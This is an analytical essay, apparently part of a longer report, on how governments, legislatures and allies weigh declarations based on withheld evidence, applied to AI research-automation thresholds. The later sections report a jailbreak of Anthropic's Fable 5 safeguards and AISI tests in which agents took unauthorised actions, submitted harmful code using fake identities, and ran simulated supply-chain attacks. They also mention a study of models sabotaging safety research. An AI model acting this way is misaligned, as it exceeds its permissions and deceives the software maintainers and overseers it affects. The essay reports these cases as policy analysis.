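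Even a perfectly calibrated formula leaves random error. The government put its uncertainty at a factor of two, meaning the true yield would be between half and twice the estimate 95% of the time. If a country tests at exactly the 150-kiloton limit, about half the estimates will exceed it. If it does so 20 times, the chance that at least one estimate exceeds 250 kilotons is about 79%. Someone who looked only at the highest estimate could conclude that the country had flagrantly violated the limit, even though it had complied every time.

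The Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had central estimates above the 150-kiloton limit. When analysts applied the same methods to American tests, about as many appeared to exceed it. The spread of estimates was no wider than expected if both countries had complied. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, had reached a similar conclusion about the Soviet tests and presented it to a Senate committee 12 days before the administration's March report. Its view deserves extra weight because a weapons laboratory had little reason to make a test ban look easy to enforce.

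Outside scientists could join this argument because seismic waves reach everyone's instruments. In *The Verification of a Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban*, Sykes and Evernden (1982) had already argued that seismic networks could monitor even a total ban, despite extreme efforts to hide explosions. Both seismologists later contributed to the congressional study, so it was not a fully independent check on their views. But its advisory panel also included a former CIA director and Jack Ruina, who had chaired the White House panel on the Vela flash.

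Some experts thought distant seismometers could not estimate yields accurately enough to verify the treaty. *Test ban compliance*, an article in the journal Science, made this argument. The administration took a similar position, opposing ratification unless the Soviets agreed to better verification, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*. But if the estimates were too uncertain to show that the Soviets were complying, they were also weak evidence for the accusation that the Soviets were cheating.

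The treaty's protocol would have helped, since it required each side to share geological data and the yields of two calibration explosions for each distinct testing area. But it would take effect only on ratification, which the Senate was delaying partly because yields were hard to measure. Many experts also doubted the data would be useful unless someone could check the yields the Soviets reported.

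The two governments eventually settled the matter by measuring explosions directly. An American technique called CORRTEX measures how fast the shock wave crushes a cable in a hole beside the bomb, which gives the yield to within a factor of about 1.3. In 1988 each country measured an explosion at the other's test site. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence spent more than two years studying how well the United States could monitor the treaty and a companion treaty on peaceful explosions. In 1990 the Senate approved both, with new protocols that allowed on-site measurements.

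Anthropic's pace-of-progress threshold has the same two weaknesses. If assessors choose too slow a baseline, every later estimate will be too high, just as the Nevada formula inflated estimates of Soviet yields. If they measure repeatedly near the threshold, some results will exceed it by chance. The big difference is that a company's research produces no signal that outsiders can record on their own instruments, as they could with Soviet tests.

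### Yellow rain

In September 1981 Secretary of State Alexander Haig accused Soviet-backed forces of using toxins as weapons in Laos and Cambodia. Haig and his successor, George Shultz, later listed about 400 alleged attacks. Hmong refugees, members of an ethnic group that had fought on the American side in Laos, described a yellow substance falling from aircraft like rain and handed in leaves and bark with yellow spots. A laboratory at the University of Minnesota reported finding trichothecenes, poisons that some fungi make, in samples from the sites and from alleged victims.

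Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist, was one of the main challengers of the US government's yellow rain claims. *The Yellow Rain Affair* (Meselson and Robinson, 2008) gives the critics' side but relies heavily on the government's declassified telegrams.

The yellow spots discredited the charge. In January 1982 a British defence scientist looked at a sample under a microscope and saw that it was mostly pollen. Scientists in several countries examined at least 100 more samples and found the same. American officials replied that the attackers had added pollen to the toxin so that it would lodge in people's lungs, and an intelligence analyst called it a "clever, clever mixture".

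Joan Nowicke, a pollen specialist at the Smithsonian Institution, examined samples from both Meselson and the US Army. The pollen came from plant families common in Southeast Asia, and no two spots contained the same mixture, even on a single leaf. Both findings made it unlikely that the spots were a weapon from a Soviet factory. Thomas Seeley, who had studied bees in Thailand, suggested that the spots were bee droppings. In March 1984 he and Meselson watched a swarm, flying almost too high to see, drop hundreds of thousands of identical-looking spots over an acre or more.

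The bee theory explained the spots but not the toxins. Kucewicz (1985) pointed out in *The 'Bee Feces' Theory Undone*, a Wall Street Journal article, that Meselson had given up the idea that the toxins were natural contaminants after samples from Thailand tested negative. This was a fair objection, because if bee droppings in the region do not normally contain the toxins, either somebody put them there or the Minnesota results were wrong.

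Most of the evidence suggests that the results were wrong. An American army laboratory tested 251 environmental samples and found no trichothecenes. British scientists found none in about 70 samples, and neither group could confirm the highest level Minnesota had reported. Minnesota had also reported toxins in 24 of the 146 people whom an internal army report listed as controls, meaning people who had not been in an alleged attack. In monkeys, the toxin's breakdown product was a useful sign of poisoning for only about six hours, but the refugees gave blood weeks after the alleged attacks.

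The interviews were faulty too. In 1979 army doctors questioned only refugees who claimed to have seen or suffered an attack, and began by asking about their health "prior to this incident". METR found the same kind of fault in Anthropic's staff survey, where the wording hinted at the expected answer. A joint State and Defense Department team later questioned some of the witnesses again. One man who had described attacks he saw "with his own eyes" now said he had only heard about them. In November 1985 the team told Washington that the information on attacks against the Hmong was too incomplete or implausible to support any conclusion.

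The government did not publish the team's view, and the critics learned of it only by requesting the telegrams under the Freedom of Information Act. Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson (1987), in *Yellow Rain*, noted that the administration had repeated the charge to Congress that year. The United States had still not retracted the charge when Tucker (2001) reviewed the case.

Critics could make their case because refugees had given samples of the yellow spots to officials from several countries, so no single government controlled the evidence. If the United States had held and classified every sample, outsiders would have had only refugees' memories and one laboratory's figures to argue about. Anyone can test a released AI model, as with the yellow spots, but a second laboratory can examine an unreleased model that helps a company with its research only if the company allows it.

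### The vote on Syria

On August 21, 2013, a chemical attack on suburbs of Damascus killed hundreds of people. Eight days later Prime Minister David Cameron asked the House of Commons to agree that a strong response might require military action. Any British strikes would have needed a second vote.

The British government published its case that morning in *Syria* (2013), by the Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for ministers. The committee judged it "highly likely" that the Syrian government was responsible. It reasoned mostly by elimination, arguing that a large chemical attack had clearly taken place, that the opposition could not have carried out one on that scale, and that the Syrian government had used chemical weapons at least 14 times before. It relied less on secret intelligence, which it called "limited but growing". Its chairman wrote that some of this intelligence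 was highly sensitive but that Cameron had seen all of it.

This summary was good in several ways. It gave a standard probability term and a confidence level, and admitted that the committee was less confident about why the government would attack at that moment. The only marked redaction evidently covered a commander's name. But readers could not see the intelligence, or how the committee had established the 14 earlier attacks. The Irish Times' *British report on attack is informed speculation* criticised the summary for a striking lack of scientific evidence. One MP, quoted in Parallel Parliament's *Syria and the Use of Chemical Weapons Debate* (2013), called it "the bare bones".

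A day after the British summary, the US government published its own, which put the number of deaths at 1,429, compared with "at least 350" in the British one. The two figures do not contradict each other, but the large gap gave readers another reason to wonder what each government was counting.

The Commons rejected the government's motion by 285 votes to 272, according to the UK Parliament's *House of Commons debate on Syria*. It also rejected an opposition amendment that would have required "compelling evidence" of Syrian responsibility before any British action. Strong (2015) notes in *Interpreting the Syria vote* that no prime minister had lost a vote on military action since 1782.

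Iraq came up constantly. Watson (2018), in *Pacifism or Pragmatism?*, counted how often certain words appeared in the debate:

| Word | Mentions |
|---|---|
| United Nations | 181 |
| Evidence | 114 |
| Iraq | 100 |
| Intelligence | 83 |
| Strategy or objective | 70 |

These counts are a crude guide. Cameron added to the total for Iraq by insisting that Syria was different, and MPs who found the evidence convincing still had to use the word. The speeches are more revealing. Many MPs who mentioned Iraq used it as a reason to distrust intelligence in general, without saying what was wrong with this case. According to Strong, one Labour MP vowed never again to believe an assurance from any prime minister.

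Jack Straw, foreign secretary during the invasion of Iraq, thought the Iraq war had "raised the bar" for military action. *House of Commons* (2013), Hansard's official record, shows that he also thought the Syrian government was probably guilty. He still opposed the strikes, mainly because Cameron had not explained what they would achieve.

Some MPs did engage with the evidence, and they focused on the weakness the committee had admitted, which was the lack of a clear motive. George Galloway agreed that the Syrian government was bad enough to have carried out the attack but asked whether it was "mad enough" to do so while UN inspectors were in the country. The committee's admission gave sceptical MPs an argument, but they would probably have noticed the missing motive anyway, and hiding the committee's doubts would have repeated one of the mistakes made over Iraq.

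Scholars disagree about why the motion failed. Watson blames the lack of a convincing strategy. Strong gives more weight to distrust of secret intelligence, but also points out that most MPs voted with their party and that only about a tenth of MPs spoke. Seven MPs could have reversed the result by switching sides, so almost any of these factors could have been decisive.

Julian Lewis, a Conservative MP, suggested letting the Intelligence and Security Committee see the secret material. Its members had top-secret clearance and included both supporters and opponents of military action. If opponents of the strikes had read the intelligence and endorsed the finding, other sceptics would have had a good reason to believe it. Cameron said he would consider the idea, but the House voted that night. A legislature that wants this kind of review for a declaration on AI would need to choose its cleared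 reviewers in advance.

Twelve days after the vote, Human Rights Watch's *Syria* (2013) reported that the available evidence "strongly suggests" Syrian government forces were responsible. In 2014 MPs approved air strikes against the Islamic State group in Iraq. That time, as Strong observes, ministers did not have to rely on secret intelligence because the group had published videos of its killings. Public support was 57%, compared with 22% for intervention in Syria the year before. According to the Hansard Society's *Does Parliament decide on war?*, Theresa May ordered strikes on the Syrian government in 2018, like those MPs had rejected in 2013, without a prior vote, and MPs declined to censure her.

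### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the US government issued an order against two of Anthropic's models. The order concerned the models' safeguards and who could use them, not research automation. But it was a drastic step based on evidence the public could not see, and people had to decide whether to believe the government.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9 as a public version of Mythos 5, a model with strong hacking skills that only selected organisations could use. On June 12 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including citizens of allied countries and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not immediately tell foreign nationals from other users, so it switched both models off for everyone.

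According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the department did not explain its security concern in the letter, and officials had described their evidence only verbally. The company understood that somebody had found a way around Fable's safeguards that involved asking the model to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and found that it had exposed a few minor, already known flaws. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too.

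The next day David Sacks, formerly the administration's AI chief and now co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, defended the order on X. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he said a partner trusted by both sides had found a way past the barriers between Fable and Mythos's hacking skills. By his account, officials asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Sacks said the government then acted "reluctantly" and would lift the restriction once Anthropic had fixed the flaw. He said this was his belief after talking to people inside and outside government, so it was not an official statement of reasons.

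Unnamed sources gave other reasons. One told Semafor that the White House had acted partly because it suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not mentioned this when they discussed the bypass. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an official who told Axios that the model had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its national security systems.

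These explanations could all be true, but they imply different conditions for ending the ban. Anthropic could repair a safeguard but not strengthen the government's computers. Because officials had not put their reasons in writing, nobody outside could tell which condition mattered or whether the company had met it. The government had also not finished the classified framework for testing such models, so there was no agreed standard.

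Many observers suspected that the June order was retaliation. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the administration had responded by labelling the company a "supply chain risk". A federal judge temporarily blocked that label. The day after the order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth posted that every passing day proved the Pentagon right to have thrown Anthropic out. Brown, in *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model*, thought the order looked like payback. She also asked why flaws supposedly too dangerous for allies were safe in the hands of Americans.

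The order alone is weak evidence of motive, since either alarmed or vengeful officials might have issued it. If Anthropic was right that GPT-5.5 could do the same things, the government had singled out one company. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, thought the response was "way out of line" with the research behind it. But the warning reportedly came from Amazon, which has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and had little to gain from a ban. The threat is therefore unlikely to have been wholly invented, though officials could have seized on a real but minor problem.

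Bloomberg published the Commerce Department's letter on June 16, but the letter settled little. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the department cited a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China but did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible.

On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes his determination that "appropriate safeguards are in place". Both models were fully available again on July 1. A ban of less than three weeks could mean that Anthropic had fixed a serious flaw, or that there had never been one. A short public description of the flaw and the repair would have let security researchers judge which was more likely.

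### What affected the reception

| Case | Prior trust | Cost of the action sought | Independent evidence | Later confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet nuclear tests | Many Americans distrusted the Soviet government | Low: delay ratification and seek better measurements | Strong: outside scientists had their own recordings | Statistical studies were consistent with compliance |
| Yellow rain | Many Americans distrusted the Soviet government | Low: condemn the alleged attacks | Strong: several countries had samples | Evidence contradicted the charge, but the government did not withdraw it |
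| Syria | Low, because of Iraq | High: possible military action | Strong that an attack took place, weaker on who was responsible | Later evidence supported the finding |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Low, because of the Pentagon dispute | High for Anthropic and its users | Some: the company and an outside expert assessed the bypass | None in public |

How well a charge was received was a poor guide to whether it was true. The charge against Syria has the best later support, but it failed in Parliament, while the yellow rain charge stayed in official reports for years. Four cases are too few to show which factor mattered most, especially as several factors changed together. In the Syrian case, trust was low and the proposed response was military action, so nobody can say how MPs would have treated the same evidence if Cameron had asked only for sanctions.

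Whether people believe a declaration also depends on how much they already trust the accused. Americans who already thought the Soviet government would cheat needed little evidence to believe that it had. The Syrian government was at least as unpopular, but MPs' distrust of their own government's intelligence mattered more. An AI company that declares it has *not* crossed a threshold is in a weaker position than any of the accusing governments, because it is also the party under suspicion.

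The burden a response would impose affects how closely people examine the evidence. The charges against the Soviet Union required little of most Americans, and officials could repeat them for years without legislators having to vote on them. Cameron's motion got intense scrutiny within hours, though much of it was about the strikes. A declaration that leads only to tighter security at one AI company may get little scrutiny. A government that wanted to halt AI development should expect resistance even from people who accept its finding. It could ask legislators to vote first on the finding and then separately on the response, which would at least show which one they rejected.

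Independent evidence helps most when it bears on the point in dispute. Cameron cited 95 videos of the Syrian attack, but they mainly showed that people had been poisoned, which few MPs doubted. Public benchmark scores would likewise do little to settle whether AI or extra chips had sped up a company's research.

### Famous failures

These cases may make secret evidence look less reliable than it is, because historians, journalists and inquiries return to declarations that proved false far more often than to those that proved true. Suppose governments make 100 declarations on withheld evidence and 10 are false. If writers revisit 80% of the false ones and 5% of the true ones, about 64% of the cases they revisit will be false.

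The Soviet charges show the danger of generalising from the failures. The compliance reports that repeated the yellow rain allegation also accused the Soviet Union of building an illegal radar station near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The Soviet government admitted in 1989 that the radar broke a treaty. American officials had also suspected since 1980 that an anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk came from a secret weapons plant, while Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Meselson at first found the Soviet explanation plausible, but a team he later led to the city reported in 1994 that the victims had been downwind of a military laboratory on the day the anthrax escaped.

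## Convincing allied governments

Allied governments are better placed than the public to judge a declaration. They have staff with security clearances and agreements for protecting each other's secrets, so the declaring government can show them classified evidence. Many can also check part of the claim with their own satellites, spies or laboratories. But they have more to lose from a mistake. They would waste money and time if they halted their own AI projects over a false finding, and might have no defences ready if they ignored a true one. Allies can also feel pressure to agree in public, whatever they privately think, because many depend on the declaring government for protection or technology.

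### Why states sit on useful intelligence

A government that catches another state breaking a rule often cannot prove it without revealing how it knows. If it publishes a recording of a phone call, for example, the speakers learn that someone is listening. Carnegie and Carson (2019) argue in *The Disclosure Dilemma* that international organisations can ease this problem by keeping secrets. States will share more with an organisation that can analyse sensitive intelligence and act on it without circulating it widely.

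Suppose a government values convincing an international body at 10 and keeping its intelligence source at 50. If publishing the evidence brings a 40% chance of losing the source, the expected loss is 20, so the government stays silent. If sharing it through a confidential channel cuts that chance to 5%, the expected loss is 2.5, and sharing is worthwhile.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, is the main example. In a closed session in February 1993, American officials showed its board classified satellite photographs of two suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea, and the board then demanded access to both. Carnegie and Carson found that when the agency became better at protecting intelligence, member states shared more with it and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. The fall in undeclared facilities is harder to attribute to the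 change than the increase in sharing, because many things affect whether a state builds a secret facility.

Confidential channels give more influence to the states with the best intelligence, because those states choose which violations the organisation hears about. In *International Verification and Intelligence*, Acton (2014) describes risks for both the intelligence agencies and the organisations, but considers sharing critical to verifying arms control agreements. For example, in 1999 newspapers reported that American intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop for its own purposes. The reports badly damaged the inspectors' reputation for neutrality.

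No international organisation has a comparable role in AI. A government that wanted to show allies its evidence about research automation would have to do so country by country, and it might need the company's consent to share proprietary records.

### Iraq, Salisbury and Ukraine

Three accusations from the past 25 years show how differently allies can respond to secret evidence.

| Case | What the accuser shared | With whom | What allies could check |
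|---|---|---|---|
| Iraqi weapons, 2003 | Intercepted conversations, satellite photographs and informants' stories | The UN Security Council, on live television | UN inspectors could visit sites in Iraq, and Germany had access to the main informant |
| Skripal poisoning, 2018 | The identity of the poison, and intelligence on Russian motives and methods | EU and NATO governments, mostly in private | An international body could take its own samples |
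| Invasion of Ukraine, 2021–22 | Troop movements, war plans and expected pretexts | Allies in private, then the public in selected parts | Satellites could see the troops but not the plans |

Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the American case against Iraq on February 5, 2003, building on the flawed intelligence estimate of the previous October. He cited four human sources for his claim that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories. The main source, codenamed Curveball, was an Iraqi engineer who had fled to Germany. German intelligence had not let the Americans question him freely and had warned them that it could not verify his story, and in 2011 he admitted that he had lied. American military intelligence had already labelled another of the four sources a fabricator, but the warning did not reach Powell.

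On the day of the speech, ten governments hoping to join NATO declared the evidence compelling. They could hardly have checked it in a few hours, and they needed American support for their membership. Germany knew more about Curveball than anyone, and its foreign minister, Joschka Fischer, said he was not convinced while the American defence secretary was in the audience. Fischer's doubt deserved much more weight than the ten endorsements.

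The inspectors' checks were also beginning to produce results. Nine days after the speech, their leader, Hans Blix, told the council that the activity in one set of Powell's photographs could just as easily have been routine. In March, less than two weeks before the invasion began, the IAEA's head reported finding no evidence that Iraq's aluminium tubes were for enriching uranium.

Britain had more success in 2018. On March 4, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter in Salisbury. British government scientists identified the poison as a Novichok, a type of nerve agent that the Soviet Union had developed. Prime Minister Theresa May announced that Russia was "highly likely" to be responsible. British officials briefed NATO, and May briefed other EU leaders privately at a summit on March 22. The leaders agreed with her finding and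 saw no plausible alternative. Within days, more than twenty countries had announced they would expel a total of over 100 Russian diplomats.

Britain's allies expelled Russian diplomats before the independent check was complete. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons took its own samples and on April 12 confirmed Britain's identification of the poison, but it did not say who had used it. Allies still had to rely on British intelligence and their own judgement for that. Expelling diplomats is a fairly minor step that a government can later reverse. Even so, Austria and Greece expelled nobody, although their leaders had accepted the finding, so an ally that declines to act has not necessarily rejected the evidence.

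From late 2021, American officials warned allies that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine. They briefed leaders and NATO ambassadors in private, then published some of the intelligence, including a claim that Russia planned to film a fake Ukrainian attack. Allies could see more than 100,000 Russian troops near the border, but there was disagreement about what President Putin intended to do with them. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, later said that French intelligence had expected the losses from conquering Ukraine to deter Russia. Germany's foreign intelligence chief was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had to leave by road.

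The French argument was reasonable, since the invasion did cause Russia enormous losses. But France was less confident than the Americans in US intelligence about Putin's plans, and memories of Iraq made some allies slower to accept it. Many American officials also misjudged the war, expecting Kyiv to fall within days.

A declaration about research automation would probably resemble the Ukraine warnings more than the Salisbury case. Allies could see the chips, the data centres and the released models, but they would disagree about what was happening inside the company. Responding might also require much more of them than expelling diplomats did.

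### A test too small to identify

In a current dispute about a suspected Chinese nuclear test, allies have their own instruments, but the signal was too weak to settle the matter. On February 6, 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told a conference in Geneva that China had conducted a nuclear explosive test on June 22, 2020. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that the United States had never before directly accused China of violating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which both countries have signed but not ratified.

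DiNanno alleged that China had hidden its testing by decoupling, which means setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity so that less of its energy reaches the surrounding rock. In hard rock like that at Lop Nur, China's former test site, this can make an explosion look 20 to 40 times smaller. A 300-ton test would then look like one of 7.5 to 15 tons.

On February 17 another American official, Christopher Yeaw, gave the exact time of the event and a magnitude of 2.75. NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) quotes his view that there was "very little possibility" of anything other than an explosion.

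The treaty's monitoring organisation, which runs a worldwide network of sensors, was much less certain. The same day, CTBTO (2026) confirmed that the network had detected two very small seismic events at that time, 12 seconds apart. The network can identify only nuclear tests of about 500 tonnes or more, and these events were far below that level. The organisation could not assess their cause with confidence from this data alone.

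China had already used an earlier statement from the organisation as a rebuttal. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) published an interview in which one of its ambassadors pointed out that the network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test. This is weak evidence of innocence, because the network would probably not have identified a test this small.

NORSAR, an independent Norwegian foundation that watches for nuclear tests, also could neither confirm nor refute the charge. It found a signal whose mix of waves was consistent with an explosion, but an earthquake can produce a similar pattern, and NORSAR had good data from only one station. Satellite images did not help, according to CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) searched the network's data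 with a more sensitive method and found 30 possible events in the wider region over three days. Their timing suggested that most came from mining and other industry, so a small signal there is not remarkable in itself.

*China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), from the German research institute SWP, calls the evidence inconclusive but takes the charge more seriously. It interprets the second event as the cavity collapsing after the blast. However, the monitoring organisation's approximate coordinates put the two events almost 60 kilometres apart. That distance does not fit a collapse unless the locations are badly wrong, which they could be with signals this weak.

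SWP also multiplies the American estimate of 10 tons by the decoupling factor to get 200 to 400 tons, and argues that such a large explosion was probably nuclear. This argument is partly circular, because the larger figure assumes that China used a cavity to hide the blast, which is part of what the United States has to prove. Without that assumption, the explosion was only about 10 tons, which conventional explosives could produce.

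The United States may have better evidence that it has not published. SWP thinks further disclosure would help but accepts that there are good reasons to protect sources. *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), from the Polish institute PISM, noted in February that no other government or intelligence service had confirmed the charge. Besides the thin data, allies have a political reason for caution. President Trump announced in October 2025 that the United States would resume nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with others, so an ally that endorsed the charge would also help justify American tests.

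The treaty provides ways to investigate small explosions, but states can use them only after it enters into force, which requires nine more ratifications, including those of the United States and China. Meanwhile, the United States has tried other methods. *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report of quiet talks with China. *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the United States set off conventional explosives underground on September 30 to improve its detection of small nuclear blasts.

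The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans nuclear explosions of any size, but its shared monitoring network identifies only fairly large ones. For smaller explosions, allies depend on what individual governments choose to show them. AI research automation leaves a similar gap, because thresholds concern the work inside a company, and allied governments mostly see the models it produces.

### What allied institutes can examine

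Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before release under voluntary arrangements with their developers. In September 2025, Anthropic said it had given government researchers models at several stages of development, non-public versions, and internal security information (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*).

An ally that can independently test a model before its release can publish findings that are unwelcome to the developer. AISI's work on GPT-6 Astra is a recent example. The British government told ITPro that the institute had tested the model before its public release (*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). On September 28, 2026, AISI reported that in simulations the model carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more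 often than OpenAI's earlier models did.

According to Ticong, AI agents also took 19 unauthorised actions during an earlier set of 122 AISI hacking tests, 17 of them involving Anthropic's Mythos 5. In one case, an agent submitted harmful code to a public software project and used fake identities to push for its approval. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some safeguards, so the tests did not reflect ordinary use. But a developer or the US government could reasonably ask about an institute's security before lending it a more capable model.

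One AISI study came close to the subject of research automation. It tested whether four models, including an unreleased snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, would sabotage AI safety research, and found no confirmed sabotage. However, AISI used a simulation of a company's internal coding environment and did not observe the real one. The access that Anthropic described in 2025 covered models, safeguards and security, but not the compute records, staff surveys and internal scores that METR later used to estimate the pace of research.

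Other allies generally have less access to models. Singapore's institute took part in the secure test of a small Google model. An international network of AI institutes started its joint testing in 2024 on Llama 3.1, which anyone could download. The European Commission has legal powers that AISI lacks. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand documents from developers of the most capable general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself. But the act mainly covers models on the European market, so it may not cover a model that an American company uses only for its own research.

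### When the United States closes the door

Allies' access to American models also depends on the US government. The June 2026 directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 covered allied governments, many of which were already using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

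Bruno Retailleau, a former French interior minister who was running for president, wrote that a country dependent on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight". He was not speaking for the French government, but Just Security describes similar fears among British and other European leaders. The timing made matters worse, because the G7 countries were about to meet in France and several allies were already trying to rely less on American technology. In a memorandum a week before the directive, the president had also insisted that no company should be able to cut off AI systems that American forces depend on, but the government then made Anthropic do much the same to American allies.

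The directive also removed the simplest way to check the government's claim. While both models were switched off, an allied institute could not test the reported bypass of Fable's safeguards and compare the results with other models' results.

A narrower dispute followed in September, when Anthropic did not give AISI its new Mythos 5.1 model before release, the first time it had left the institute out. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. An official said the government wanted to secure American systems first. That could justify a short delay, but British officials worried about a wider protectionist trend. Ticong notes that AISI had been allowed to test Mythos 5, even though that model's release was similarly restricted.

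The White House had dropped the request by October 11, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, cites a report that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had privately lobbied for the change. Britain regained access, but it had learned that a request from a foreign government could interrupt that access. If the United States declared that an American model had crossed a research automation threshold, it might want to restrict the model immediately, when allies would most need to test it.

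### Ways to let allies check

The quickest option is to share the evidence through intelligence channels. Allies would then see more than the public does, but the declarer would still choose what to show them. Allies should ask for the strongest evidence against the finding, any dissents, and the origin of each important source. If Powell's audience had known that one of his four sources was a suspected fabricator, they would have had a good reason to ask about the other three.

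Joint testing gives allies evidence of their own. Britain and the United States have tested a Chinese model together, and they could do the same with an American one. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* points out that government testers can also draw on secret threat information that private evaluators lack. The institute expected its most thorough tests to take several weeks, and it thought the science was too young to certify a model as safe. Joint tests would not measure the pace of research, so allies would need the company's records to judge it.

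Placing allied reviewers inside the company would fill that gap. A British reviewer working alongside METR's team at Anthropic could examine the compute records and interview researchers. But companies may be reluctant to open their records to a foreign government that supports a competitor. An order like the June directive, which covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, could also shut out an allied reviewer on the day of the declaration unless the two governments had already agreed on an exemption.

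Another option is for each allied government to assess the evidence separately and publish its own probability. This is expensive, and few governments have enough qualified people, but it shows disagreements that a joint statement tends to hide. Before Russia invaded Ukraine, for example, American and French analysts accepted the same troop counts but disagreed about Putin's intentions. An outsider who knew this would have understood the uncertainty better than someone who had read only a carefully worded joint statement.

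Parallel findings are much less useful if they all rest on the same source. Suppose a listener is initially 50% confident that a finding is true, and each ally would endorse 80% of true findings and 20% of false ones. Three independent endorsements should raise the listener's confidence to about 98%. If all three allies relied on the same company spreadsheet and would always reach the same answer, their endorsements should raise it only to 80%, the same as a single endorsement would.

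Governments have mistaken a shared source for independent confirmation. In late 2002, France told the United States that it had its own information about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger, which seemed to support reports the Americans already had. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 report, American officials learned in March 2003 that the French assessment was based on the same forged documents the United States had given to the IAEA.

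The danger is probably greater with AI, because nearly all the evidence about the pace of research starts with one company. If Anthropic's figures understated how good its older models were, British, Japanese and American assessors could all calculate correctly and still overestimate the acceleration. Allies could reduce the risk by dividing the work, with one government writing new tests, another interviewing staff and a third examining the compute records. Each should write down its conclusion before seeing the others'. Cleared officials could then compare the sources and publish how many independent lines of evidence support the finding, without revealing what they are.
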